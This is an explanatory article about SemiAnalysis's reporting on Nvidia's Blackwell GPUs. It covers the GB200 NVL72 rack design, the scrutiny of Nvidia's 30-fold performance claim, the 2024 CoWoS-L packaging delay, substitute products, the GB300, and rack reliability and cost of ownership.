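# SemiAnalysis on Nvidia's Blackwell delays, GB200 NVL72 problems and chip roadmap

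## SemiAnalysis and the design of Nvidia's Blackwell systems, to July 2024

Blackwell is the generation of graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia, the dominant maker of chips for artificial intelligence, announced on March 18, 2024. It succeeded Hopper, which Nvidia sells as the H100 and H200. In the announcement, Nvidia (2024) named OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI among the expected customers and promised that partners would offer Blackwell products before the end of the year. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, spent the next few months working out what the new systems could do and how hard they would be to install, then reported in August that they would be late.

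Dylan Patel started SemiAnalysis alone in 2020, according to SemiAnalysis' *Dylan Patel* page, and by 2026 it had about 90 people, he said in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. Its newsletter has more than 318,000 subscribers, most of whom read it for free. The Information, in a profile retold in LongPort's *Both Analyst and Investor*, reported that the firm expected revenue above $100 million in 2026, mostly from selling reports and data to investment firms, start-ups and teams inside large technology companies, including Nvidia, which it also covers. Hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies), chip companies, investors and suppliers buy its *Accelerator & HBM Model*, which estimates chip production from orders for wafers, packaging and memory and checks the result against a separate count of shipments. SemiAnalysis also tracks factories and data centers and sends staff to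 more than 40 conferences a year. Since October 2025 it has run its own nightly speed tests. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) acknowledged in *InferenceMAX™* that Nvidia, AMD and several cloud companies supplied hardware or computing time for these tests. Patel told The Information that Nvidia once briefly barred him from its events for publishing part of what it was about to present.

### From die to rack

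A Blackwell GPU contains two large chips, or dies. Chip-printing machines can expose only a limited area at a time, and Hopper's single die, at about 800 square millimeters, was already near that limit. Nvidia therefore set two dies of this size side by side and linked them at 10 terabytes per second (TB/s), so software can treat them as one GPU. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the dies in the same package. The version in the GB200 has 186 gigabytes (GB) of usable memory, which the dies read at 8 TB/s. A fault in this packaging step caused the delay reported in August 2024.

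Nvidia's GB200 superchip combines two GPUs and one Grace CPU, Nvidia's own general-purpose processor, on a circuit board called Bianca. In its predecessor, the GH200, each GPU had its own CPU. Most customers who tried the GH200 told Nvidia that this cost too much, according to *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024), the long description of the system that SemiAnalysis published on July 17, 2024.

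Each compute tray holds two Bianca boards, with four GPUs and two CPUs between them. The GB200 NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays, for a total of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. It also has nine switch trays, each with two chips that route traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs. Data can travel between any two GPUs in the rack through a single switch.

The links run through a backplane of 5,184 copper cables at the rear, a number Patel and colleagues derived from the GPUs' bandwidth. Each GPU sends 900 GB, or 7,200 gigabits, per second and receives as much. One cable carries 200 gigabits per second in one direction, so each of the 72 GPUs needs 36 cables to send data and 36 to receive it. Optical links would have needed 648 transceivers per rack, drawing almost 20 kilowatts (kW) and costing Nvidia about $550,000, or the customer about $2.2 million at Nvidia's usual margin. Copper is cheaper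 and fails less often, but it works only over short distances, so the GPUs have to sit close together. The plugs alone strain the frame, and in October 2024 Nvidia described adding more than 100 pounds of steel so that the rack could withstand 6,000 pounds of force between its connecting parts.

Packing the GPUs this tightly concentrates the heat, and each GPU draws up to 1,200 watts. A compute tray draws up to 6.3 kW by SemiAnalysis's estimate, so 18 trays draw about 113 kW. The switch trays and power conversion losses bring the rack to nearly 124 kW. Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, rounded this to about 125 kW and gave 12 to 20 kW per rack as the standard for most data centers. Air-cooled racks of H100s typically reach a maximum of around 40 kW. Above that, a rack needs liquid cooling, which many buildings did not have.

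### Why 72 GPUs in one domain

The GPUs connected by NVLink form what engineers call a scale-up domain. On Hopper, this domain was limited to the eight GPUs in one server. Data going to GPUs in other servers had to travel over InfiniBand or Ethernet, at about 50 GB/s per GPU in each direction. Blackwell's NVLink is 18 times as fast as that and has lower latency.

Whether this matters depends on the size of the model. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, used GPT-4 as their example, relying on SemiAnalysis's earlier account of how OpenAI built it. According to that account, GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model with 55 billion parameters for attention, which relates words to one another, and 16 "experts" of 111 billion parameters each. Each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few experts. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 1,831 GB.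 Eight Blackwell GPUs have less than 1,500 GB of memory in total, so the model has to be spread across more than eight.

Suppose 16 GPUs share the model and 100 people use it at once. That many users keep all the experts busy, so the hardware has to read all 1,831 GB from memory to produce everyone's next token. The simplest way to divide the work is pipeline parallelism, in which each GPU takes a consecutive run of the model's 120 layers. The model then fits in memory, but tokens still pass through the GPUs one after another. Each user is therefore always waiting on a single GPU reading at 8,000 GB/s, and gets 8,000 ÷ 1,831, or about 4.4 tokens per second.

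Tensor parallelism instead cuts every layer into 16 slices, and all the GPUs work on each layer together. Their combined reading speed is 128,000 GB/s, and each user gets 69.9 tokens per second. Expert parallelism puts one whole expert on each GPU, along with a copy of the attention parameters. Each GPU then has 166 GB to read, and each user gets 48.2 tokens per second.

Patel and Nishball left communication between GPUs out of these calculations, but it is the reason the scale-up domain matters. Under tensor parallelism, GPUs must exchange partial results several times in every layer, and they sit idle until each exchange finishes. The wait is short within an NVLink domain, but exchanges that go outside it can erase the gain from adding GPUs. In their simulation of GPT-4 on the H200, raising the speed from about 6.3 to 6.5 tokens per second per user required splitting layers across more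 than eight GPUs, and each GPU's total output fell by about 23 percent. Output per GPU fell again past 16 GPUs and past 32.

A domain of 72 GPUs moves that first drop much further out. It also gives operators more ways to mix tensor and expert parallelism, which had only four practical combinations with eight GPUs. For a laboratory with a very large model, this means faster answers for each user at a given cost, or more users on the same hardware. A small model that fits on eight GPUs gains little. Patel and Nishball pointed out that Google had been connecting its own AI chips with copper in water-cooled groups of 64 since 2018.

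### The 30-fold claim

Nvidia's headline claim for the NVL72 was a projected speedup of up to 30 times over the same number of H100s in running large language models. A technical post by Nvidia listed the conditions as a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, a prompt of 32,768 tokens and an answer of 1,024 tokens, with the first token arriving within five seconds and a new one every 50 milliseconds after that.

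Patel and Nishball scrutinized the claim in their article of April 10, 2024. They focused less on speed than on performance per dollar of total cost of ownership (TCO), which is the purchase price plus running costs over the life of the equipment. A faster chip can be a worse buy on this measure. The H100 cost so much more than its predecessor, the A100, and had so little extra memory bandwidth, that the A100 was cheaper for running models. The H100 still sold because buyers wanted it for training, where its extra computing power mattered more. Patel and Nishball thought Nvidia faced more competition with Blackwell and was raising prices much less.

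They then looked for the source of the factor of 30, but the chip's specifications did not explain it. At 16-bit precision, a GPU in the GB200 does about two and a half times as much arithmetic per second as an H100, and it reads memory a little over twice as fast. Much of this gain came from using twice as much silicon. The air-cooled B200 improved on Hopper by only 14 percent per square millimeter, and the GB200 improved by 47 percent per watt.

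Most of the rest of the gain came from the links between GPUs and from how Nvidia set up the comparison. The launch keynote slide compared a GB200 using 4-bit numbers with an H200 using 8-bit ones, although the H200 would also have saved memory with 4-bit numbers. When SemiAnalysis removed that difference in its simulator, the 30-fold gain fell to about 18-fold. The slide also had each layer split across 64 H200s, eight times as many as NVLink connects, which is the worst arrangement for that chip.

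The long prompt also hurt the H200. Reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, so the five-second limit kept the slower chip from serving many users at once, which any GPU must do to reach high total output. With a prompt of 512 tokens, an answer of about 2,000 and the same limits on waiting time, the gain fell below eightfold. Patel and Nishball still called the improvement remarkable, and they allowed that AI agents might come to need even longer prompts, relative to their answers, than Nvidia had assumed.

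These were simulations of a machine that no customer had yet. When SemiAnalysis later tested real ones, it measured higher performance. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, found that the GB200 NVL72 reached up to 55 times the H100's performance and concluded that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had promised too little. This does not show that the April analysis was wrong, because the 55 is a peak, reached at 75 tokens per second per user, and the baseline was the H100, which has less memory bandwidth than the H200. Nvidia also lent the machines, and its engineers helped tune them.

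A comparison with the B200, which puts Blackwell GPUs in ordinary eight-GPU servers, shows more about what the large domain contributes. At 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in the rack produced almost three times as much as a B200. At 130 tokens per second, the advantage nearly disappeared, because the hardware then serves so few users at once that the work fits on eight GPUs.

### The July warning

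So the rack was worth having, at least for large models. The July article examined whether customers could install it. Patel and colleagues wrote that there were "dozens of different deployment variants", each with its own tradeoffs, although Nvidia appeared to have released a standard rack that people would simply plug in.

They sorted these into four main types. The two that mattered most both give 72 GPUs in one NVLink domain, and differ in whether the GPUs sit in one rack or two:

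| | NVL72 | NVL36x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 1 | 2, side by side |
| Power per rack | about 120 kW | about 66 kW |
| Total power | about 124 kW | about 132 kW |
| NVLink switch chips | 18 | 36 |
| Hops between GPUs | 1 | 1 within a rack, 2 across |
| Cables between racks | none | 162 |

Patel and colleagues expected most buyers to choose the two-rack version in 2025, because their data centers could not power and cool 120 kW in one rack. They expected this even though the two-rack version uses more power and its NVLink copper costs more than twice as much. The second hop also adds a delay, but they thought nobody would notice it in training and hardly anyone would in everyday use. Only one hyperscaler, which they did not name, planned to make the single rack its main version. They expected the single rack to be rare elsewhere until Blackwell Ultra, the improved second version of the chip.

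The other two types served narrower needs. One used a board called Ariel, with a CPU for every GPU. SemiAnalysis expected its main buyer to be Meta, which would use it to recommend posts and advertisements. The other, due in the second quarter of 2025, replaced Nvidia's Grace with conventional x86 processors. It would cost less up front, but the link between CPU and GPU would be much slower. Nvidia had also advertised a domain of 576 GPUs, which would be too spread out to connect with copper. SemiAnalysis put the extra parts at more than $5.6 million per system, before Nvidia's margin, and expected practically no one to buy one.

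Operators also had to connect the racks to each other. Nvidia's new network cards were not ready, so the first GB200s would ship with the same cards as the H100, which did not suit the new rack well. In the usual layout, the GPUs in the same position in every tray connect to the same network switch. With 18 trays, each 64-port switch would use 18 ports for GPUs and another 18 to connect to the rest of the network. Operators could leave the remaining 28 ports idle or give up the layout.

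Customers who wanted to use their own parts faced extra engineering work. Amazon planned to install network cards of its own design. Nvidia's standard cooling plate fits Nvidia's cards but not Amazon's, so Amazon had to redo the thermal engineering. It also had to add separate switch chips and use the taller trays of the two-rack version, which have room for air cooling at the front. Patel and colleagues expected these changes to delay Amazon, and noted that Google had given up custom cards for its GB200 servers to avoid the same problems.

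In October 2024, to make installation easier, Nvidia published its rack and tray designs for others to build on. With Vertiv, a maker of power and cooling equipment, it also released a ready-made plan for 7-megawatt GB200 clusters. Nvidia said the plan could cut installation time by up to half, since data center operators would no longer have to design the power, cooling and floor layout from scratch.

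## The production delay reported in August 2024

SemiAnalysis says that on July 22, 2024, five days after publishing its long description of the GB200, it told paying clients in its *Accelerator Model* that Nvidia would miss its Blackwell production targets. The Information, a technology news site, first reported the delay publicly on August 2, and SemiAnalysis published the article *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* on August 4.

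The Information's sources were two unnamed people who help produce the chip and its server hardware. *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) relayed their main claims that a design flaw would delay the chips by at least three months, that Nvidia had told Microsoft about the delay that week, and that large shipments would not begin until the first quarter of 2025. Bisnow's *Nvidia Chip Delay Could Slow Big Tech’s AI Data Center Push* reported that Microsoft, Google and Meta had ordered tens of billions of dollars' worth of the chips, and that the delay threatened their plans to open large data centers early in 2025. Nvidia would not discuss what it had told customers and said only that production was "on track to ramp" later in the year, which did not rule out a delay.

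### The fault in the package

SemiAnalysis gave an engineering explanation for the delay. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, also assembles them into packages using a family of methods called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). The GPU dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer called an interposer, whose fine wiring connects them. The interposer sits on the substrate, a base with coarser wiring that connects the package to the circuit board.

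Hopper used CoWoS-S, in which the interposer is a single slab of silicon. Silicon can hold very fine wiring, but it is brittle, and a thin slab gets harder to handle as it gets larger. A large slab also costs more because the chip-printing machine has to expose it in sections and stitch the patterns together. Patel and colleagues put the practical limit at about 3.5 times the area the machine can expose at once, a size TSMC had already reached with AMD's MI300. Blackwell's two full-size dies take up nearly twice the area of a single exposure, and the memory needs more space beside them.

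CoWoS-L replaces the slab with an organic layer, which is less brittle. Organic wiring alone cannot carry enough signals between chips, so TSMC embeds small silicon bridges in the layer where neighboring chips need a fast connection. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia partners indirectly confirm Blackwell B200 GPU delay* puts the upper limit for this method at six times the exposure area. Blackwell was the first high-volume product to use it, and Nvidia and TSMC planned to increase production quickly to more than a million chips a quarter.

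The new method combines materials that expand by different amounts when heated. The dies and bridges are silicon, while the layer around the bridges is organic and expands more. Assembly requires heat, and as the package warms and cools, the parts pull against each other, which can warp the whole stack. The connections are tiny and closely spaced, so even slight bending can strain or separate them.

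Warping is especially troublesome at the bridges that carry the 10 TB/s link between the two GPU dies. Each bridge lies beneath the edges of both dies, and its contacts have to line up with the solder bumps on each. If TSMC places a bridge slightly off, or if the bridge shifts as the package bends, the link can fail and ruin an expensive package.

Patel and colleagues stated as fact that packaging problems, both at TSMC and in Nvidia's design, were limiting supply. They were less sure of the exact defect, reporting as rumor that the bridges needed a redesign and that Nvidia was redesigning the top few metal wiring layers of the GPU die and its bumps. Yet they then called this a primary cause of a delay of several months, which is firmer than a rumor warrants.

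They also attributed the delay to a shortage of CoWoS-L capacity, which was unrelated to any defect. TSMC had spent years building up capacity for CoWoS-S instead, mostly for Nvidia. It was building a new plant, AP6, for CoWoS-L and converting CoWoS-S lines at an existing plant, AP3. Without the conversion, the old lines would have been partly idle while Blackwell production waited for new ones. Patel and colleagues expected the conversion to make output rise unevenly, so fixing the design would not immediately return supply to the planned level.

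Patel and colleagues also listed power delivery faults, overheating, leaking water connectors and circuit board difficulties in the GB200 racks, but judged most of them minor and not the reason for the lower volumes. In November, The Information reported that Blackwell was overheating in some racks. Nvidia replied that it was "normal and expected" for certain customers to have to reconfigure their racks (Confino, 2024).

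### Nvidia's account

Nvidia first acknowledged a production problem in its quarterly results on August 28, 2024, writing that it had changed the Blackwell GPU mask "to improve production yield". A mask is the plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and yield is the share of chips that come out usable. Nvidia expected production to start ramping up in the fiscal fourth quarter, which ran from late October 2024 to late January 2025, and to bring in several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue.

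Nvidia's gross margin also fell from 78.4 to 75.1 percent in one quarter, mainly because the company had set money aside for low-yielding Blackwell material and was selling more new products. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4* reported a writedown of $908 million, mostly for failed Blackwell parts.

When an analyst asked Jensen Huang directly about packaging, he answered that the mask change was complete and that the chip had needed no functional changes. He did not mention packaging, and a chip can work as designed but still be hard to assemble in large numbers. The Next Platform nevertheless thought his answer settled the matter, reasoning that investors and the regulator would be angry if Nvidia had not disclosed further problems.

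Huang was more direct in October. "We had a design flaw in Blackwell," he said, according to TechCentral's *Nvidia Blackwell design flaw fixed with TSMC help* (2024). He said the chip had worked but the yield was low, and "it was 100% Nvidia's fault". HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed* adds his explanation that a Blackwell computer needed seven new types of chip, all going into production at the same time. Huang credited TSMC with helping Nvidia recover and dismissed reports of tension between the companies as "fake news".

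These statements confirm that a design flaw reduced yield. They also make part of the rumor more likely, since a new mask means that Nvidia changed the die itself. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell Overcomes Delays, as GB200 Reportedly Sets for December Mass Production*, Taiwan's Commercial Times reported that Nvidia had changed six mask layers to fix instability in the metal wiring, without having to restart the chip's design process. The top wiring layers lead to the bumps where the die meets the package, so changing them could also have fixed a packaging fault.

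Nvidia never confirmed the warping or a redesign of the bridges. Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December*, a newsletter article from Taipei, also traced the problems to CoWoS-L and named warping as a key challenge, but it referred readers to SemiAnalysis for the details, so it is not fully independent support. The TrendForce summary predicted that the GB200 would use CoWoS-S for the rest of 2024, which is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's account.

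### Late chips or fewer chips

SemiAnalysis expected the fault to reduce volumes more than it delayed the first shipments. CRN's *Nvidia Delays Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs Due To Design Issues* took SemiAnalysis's estimates to mean that the B200 would slip from the third quarter of 2024 to the fourth, and the GB200 from the fourth quarter to the first quarter of 2025. Tom's Hardware concluded from the same estimates that there could still be a few GB200 racks before the end of 2024.

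The first racks came a little sooner than CRN's dates suggested. In September, Culpium's sources said NVL72 deliveries had slipped from early November to January, but that the repair had brought them forward to the first week of December. That would make the racks about a month late. TechTarget also dates Blackwell's release to early December.

The delay looks longer when measured against Nvidia's earlier promises. According to Quartz, Huang had said in the spring that Blackwell would start shipping in the second quarter. Nvidia shipped only customer samples in its fiscal second quarter, which ended on July 28, and production shipments did not begin until the fourth quarter. In February 2025, Huang said that a "hiccup" had caused a delay of a couple of months. Data Center Dynamics thought this referred to overheating racks, but the remark fits the design flaw at least as well.

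Volumes are harder to judge because Nvidia never published its original production plan. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended on January 26, 2025, well above the several billion dollars Nvidia had forecast in August. But Nvidia already knew about the flaw when it made that forecast, so beating it does not show that output was back on the original plan. If Nvidia had sold a million GPUs for $11 billion, each would have sold for $11,000, far below the price of a chip of this class. Production was well short of a million a quarter, although SemiAnalysis did not say when Nvidia had meant to reach that rate.

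The shortage also continued after Nvidia fixed the design. In November, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that demand for Blackwell would exceed supply for several quarters of the fiscal year ending in January 2026. This is consistent with SemiAnalysis's forecast, but demand was so strong that Nvidia might have run short even without the design flaw.

The forecast for Hopper was more accurate. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell more Hoppers from the fourth quarter of 2024 into the first quarter of 2025 to make up for some of the missing Blackwells. Nvidia also said in August that Hopper shipments would increase in the second half of its fiscal year. Data center revenue reached $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended in January, according to Nvidia (2025). Blackwell accounted for $11 billion of that, and most of the remaining $24 billion or more came from Hopper and networking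 equipment.

### The substitutes

Nvidia had too few CoWoS-L packages for its planned products, and SemiAnalysis reported that almost all the packages would go into GB200 racks. Patel and colleagues wrote that the B100 and B200 versions planned for HGX servers, Nvidia's conventional eight-GPU machines, were "effectively now being cancelled", apart from some low initial volumes.

Taken literally, this forecast about the B200 was too strong. Eight-GPU B200 servers did reach the market, and SemiAnalysis later compared them with the GB200 rack in its speed tests. Kress said in February 2025 that Nvidia was producing Blackwell in several configurations, but the $11 billion covers all of them, so it does not show whether the HGX servers sold in large numbers.

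According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's replacement would be a smaller GPU called the B200A. It would have a single die, the B102, with four stacks of memory. That made it small enough for CoWoS-S, so TSMC could package it on its older lines, and Nvidia could also use other packaging companies such as Amkor and Samsung. Nvidia planned to use the same die in the B20, a version for China.

The B200A would have up to 144 GB of memory and read it at up to 4 TB/s, which is slower than the H200. Patel and colleagues doubted that an eight-GPU B200A server would sell well. They pointed to Meta's Llama 3, an openly available model with 405 billion parameters that many start-ups and companies wanted to run. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 810 GB. It does not fit on eight H100s, which have 640 GB in total, while eight H200s have just enough memory to hold and run it. Eight B200As would have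 1,152 GB, hardly more than eight H200s, and they expected Meta's next model to be too big for any eight-GPU Blackwell server.

They had more hope for a new air-cooled rack, the MGX GB200A NVL36, which would use an improved "Ultra" version of the B200A:

| | GB200A NVL36 (planned) | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one NVLink domain | 36 | 72 |
| Dies per GPU | 1 | 2 |
| Power per GPU | 700 W | 1,200 W |
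| Grace CPUs | 9 | 36 |
| Power per rack | about 40 kW | about 125 kW |
| Cooling | air | mostly liquid |

At 40 kW, the rack could go into many existing data centers if operators left some rows empty and kept hot and cold air apart. Each GPU would have the same NVLink speed as in the GB200 but half as much silicon to supply with data.

Air cooling would be difficult. The H100, which also draws 700 watts, had a heatsink four rack units tall, but a whole tray in the new rack would be only two. Patel and colleagues estimated that fans would use 15 to 17 percent of the power, compared with 6 to 8 percent in an H100 server. They warned that the design might not work at all, in which case Nvidia would need taller trays or fewer GPUs. Nvidia had also tried out an air-cooled rack of 64 GPUs. SemiAnalysis expected it to draw about 70 kW and never ship, because cooling it would probably require bringing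 water to the rack anyway.

According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis's date for the B200A was the second quarter of 2025, so Nvidia's results through January 2025 cannot show whether the chip or the air-cooled rack reached the market. Culpium's sources said that few customers had ordered the 36-GPU version of the GB200, a discouraging early sign for a rack of this size. However, that version used liquid cooling, so it would not have attracted the buyers Nvidia had in mind for the air-cooled rack.

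### Who got Blackwell first

The largest cloud companies were due to receive the chips first. Culpium expected Microsoft to get one of the biggest allocations and Oracle, Amazon and Meta to be among the other main customers. By February 2025, Nvidia said Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave were installing GB200 systems in their cloud regions. Kress added that shipments had begun for several clusters of 100,000 or more GPUs.

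CoreWeave was the only neocloud (a newer company that mainly rents out GPUs) in that group. In August, SemiAnalysis had named it as the kind of neocloud that would choose the GB200, because it built or refitted its own data centers and had large customers. Most of the others rented space designed for about 20 kW per rack and had trouble finding landlords who offered liquid cooling. They were also further back in line for scarce GB200s. If HGX B200s were scarce too and the air-cooled substitutes were still months away, Hopper was the practical choice.

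Charles Liang, the chief executive of the server maker Supermicro, told analysts in August 2024 that Blackwell had been "pushed out a little bit" and that his company could offer liquid-cooled H200s, from the earlier Hopper generation, instead. Some AI laboratories were already using Hopper chips on a large scale, including xAI, which had bought 100,000 H100s for its new supercomputer in Memphis.

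The Next Platform argued that Nvidia had little reason to hurry. A Blackwell GPU had twice the memory of an ordinary Hopper, so a customer who could not get a Blackwell might need two Hoppers for the same work, and Nvidia made more money that way. Customers could not count on getting Hoppers quickly either. In November, Kress said that supply constraints affected both generations, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia strong Q3, sees Hopper, Blackwell shipping in Q4*.

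## GB300 and the reliability of GB200 racks, December 2024 to the end of 2025

On December 25, 2024, when the first GB200 racks had only just shipped, SemiAnalysis reported in *Nvidia's Christmas Present* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2024) that Nvidia would release their replacement, the GB300, only six months after the GB200. The GB300 would use a revised GPU, the B300, which Nvidia markets as Blackwell Ultra.

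| | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per GPU | 186 GB usable | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| 4-bit arithmetic | baseline | about 50% more |
| Maximum power per GPU | 1,200 W | 1,400 W |
| Network card | 400 gigabits/s | 800 gigabits/s |

The extra memory comes from taller stacks, with 12 layers of memory chips instead of eight. Some of the extra arithmetic speed comes from the higher power limit. *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, March 2025) added that Nvidia had removed many of the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, and used the space for 4-bit and 6-bit arithmetic.

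Nvidia also sped up the calculation of exponentials, which attention layers need alongside their matrix multiplications. On Hopper at 8-bit precision, each of the two steps takes about 1,536 clock cycles, so running one after the other doubles the time. Programmers try to overlap them but never fully succeed, and the first Blackwell chips had the same problem. Blackwell Ultra calculates exponentials 2.5 times as fast, so imperfect overlap wastes less time.

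### Why long chains of reasoning need memory

A reasoning model may write many thousands of tokens before it answers. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token, the GPUs keep a KV cache in memory, which holds intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. This cache grows with the length of the text, and every user needs a separate one. When the memory is full, the hardware cannot take on more users, even if it has spare computing capacity.

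In the December article, Patel and colleagues simulated this with Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model, using a 1,000-token prompt and a 19,000-token output. They compared the H100 with the H200, which is the same chip with more and faster memory. The H200 generated tokens for each user 43 percent faster, in line with its higher bandwidth. But its cost per token was only about a third of the H100's, because it could serve many more users at once.

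A rough calculation gives almost the same result. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 405 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB, which leaves 235 GB for the cache. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB, which leaves 723 GB, or about three times as much.

The same calculation suggests a smaller gain from GB200 to GB300. A GB200 rack has about 13,400 GB of GPU memory and a GB300 rack about 20,700 GB. The model takes up little of either, so the room for the cache grows by only just over half. Patel and colleagues expected most of the benefit for reasoning to come from the rack itself, which lets 72 GPUs share the cache. They estimated the cost advantage of the 72-GPU racks at more than tenfold.

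Later tests showed that the value of the extra memory depends on the model. In a 2026 test with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, SemiAnalysis found that the GB300 delivered up to 2.31 times the GB200's performance per dollar, although each GPU cost 20 percent more to own and run. The extra memory allowed the work to be divided among the GPUs in a way that did not fit on the GB200. With another large model, Kimi K2.5, the GB300 cost 10 to 18 percent more per token than the GB200 at all three speeds compared in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*.

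### The board that Nvidia dropped

Patel and colleagues also expected Nvidia to supply fewer of the parts for the GB300 than for the GB200. For the GB200, Nvidia supplies the complete Bianca board, with the GPUs, CPU, memory and power regulators attached. For the GB300, Nvidia would supply the GPU on a removable module, the Grace CPU in a separate package and a small management controller. Customers would buy the rest, including removable memory for the CPU, though Nvidia would still supply the switch trays and the copper backplane.

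Hyperscalers had reason to want this, because Nvidia had let them change very little in the GB200. Amazon could design its own water-cooled board, which would let it keep its own network cards and still use the single 72-GPU rack. But each company would have to design and test much more. Patel and colleagues expected Microsoft to be among the slowest and to keep buying some GB200s in the fourth quarter of 2025.

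Nvidia seems to have abandoned the new Cordelia board before the GB300 shipped. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had gone back to the Bianca board, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reported that the bank KeyBanc thought signals were weakening in Cordelia's sockets, while the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes blamed the removable memory and Nvidia's short product cycle.

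Tom's Hardware still described the removable GPU module in an article about the GB300's shipping date, but its description closely matches SemiAnalysis's from the previous December, so it probably isn't separate evidence that Nvidia kept the module. SemiAnalysis's prediction was a reasonable account of Nvidia's plan, which Nvidia dropped because of engineering problems.

SemiAnalysis's forecast of demand was more accurate. Patel and colleagues had written that all the hyperscalers would buy the GB300 and that the GB200's delays would shift many orders to it. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Colette Kress said that the GB300 had overtaken the GB200 and made up about two-thirds of Blackwell revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Hopper had shrunk to about $2 billion of the quarter's $51 billion in data center revenue.

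These results fit DigiTimes's forecast of volume production by September. September was nine months after the first GB200 racks, so SemiAnalysis's six-month gap is correct only if counted from the larger GB200 shipments of early 2025.

The eight-GPU server was harder to predict. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that its new version, the B300 NVL16, would use a B300 with a single die. Each of its eight modules would hold two of these small packages, for 16 dies in all. They suspected that Nvidia wanted smaller packages because more of them would be usable. The chip would use CoWoS-L, unlike the single-die B200A, which was meant for the older CoWoS-S lines. Patel and colleagues took that as a sign that TSMC had largely overcome the packaging trouble behind the 2024 delay.

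The B300 that reached customers appears to have had two dies after all. In August 2025, Nvidia presented Blackwell Ultra as a two-die GPU with up to 288 GB of memory, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA details Blackwell Ultra GB300*. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of a B300 at $2.26 an hour and a GB300 GPU at $2.31. These similar costs also suggest that the B300 had two dies, because a chip with half the silicon and half the memory should cost much less.

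### One failure, one rack

While Nvidia prepared the GB300, its customers were struggling to keep GB200 racks running, partly because each rack joins so many GPUs together. When one GPU fails, the operator has to take all eight GPUs out of service in an eight-GPU H100 server, and all 72 in an NVL72 rack without spares.

For this reason, Nvidia recommended keeping at least one compute tray per rack in reserve, Patel and colleagues reported in August 2024. They thought Nvidia had chosen 72 GPUs so that operators could reserve two of the 18 trays and run the other 64 GPUs. Splitting a model across 64 GPUs is easy because they divide evenly into groups of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. A 64-GPU rack with one spare tray would leave 60, which is much less convenient.

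Spare trays help when a GPU or a tray fails, but all the trays depend on the same copper backplane. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, described the GB200 as "super touchy". Sliding in a tray too hastily can bend a pin, and the operator then has to take the whole rack out of service to repair it.

A central complaint in SemiAnalysis's *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 20, 2025) was that the backplane was still not very reliable even after long burn-in, when operators run new hardware hard to expose weak parts. Operators also told Patel and Nishball that the tools for finding backplane faults were poor, so each fault took longer to fix. Patel and Nishball urged Nvidia to improve the tools and make server manufacturers test racks more strictly before delivery.

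SemiAnalysis also said that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the GB200 NVL72. Even the most advanced labs and cloud companies could not, and frontier models were still trained on H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs. SemiAnalysis reserves its GB200 training results and detailed failure data for paying subscribers, so the free part of the article shows what operators were complaining about but gives no failure rate.

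The H100 results in the free part came from Nvidia's test scripts, run on EOS, Nvidia's internal H100 cluster. They reflect the performance of a well-tuned system, and a customer renting from an ordinary cloud company might get less.

These results also show why a new system should improve with time. On 128 H100s training a model the size of GPT-3 at 16-bit precision, software updates alone raised model FLOPs utilization (MFU) from 34 percent in January 2024 to 54 percent in December. MFU is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that is put to use. H100s had already been in mass use for a year by January 2024, so a mid-2025 comparison of the two systems matched mature H100 software against GB200 software that was still maturing.

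### How much faster the GB200 had to be

Patel and Nishball put a typical hyperscaler's full purchase cost for an eight-GPU H100 server at $250,000, including networking and storage, or about $31,000 per GPU. A GB200 rack cost $3.9 million, or about $54,000 per GPU, 1.7 times as much.

The gap in running costs was smaller, even though the GB200's GPUs use more power. Over the life of the equipment, the total cost per GPU came to about 1.6 times that of the H100. A GB200 GPU therefore has to do at least 1.6 times as much work as an H100 to be worth the money.

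This assumes that both systems keep all their GPUs busy. To allow for idle hardware, multiply 1.6 by the share of H100 time spent on useful work and divide by the same share for the GB200. The downtime figures in this table are invented to show the effect:

| Assumption | H100 in use | GB200 in use | Speedup needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No idle GPUs | 100% | 100% | 1.6 |
| Two spare GB200 trays | 100% | 89% | 1.8 |
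| Also 3% downtime for H100, 10% for GB200 | 97% | 80% | 1.9 |
| Also 3% downtime for H100, 25% for GB200 | 97% | 67% | 2.3 |

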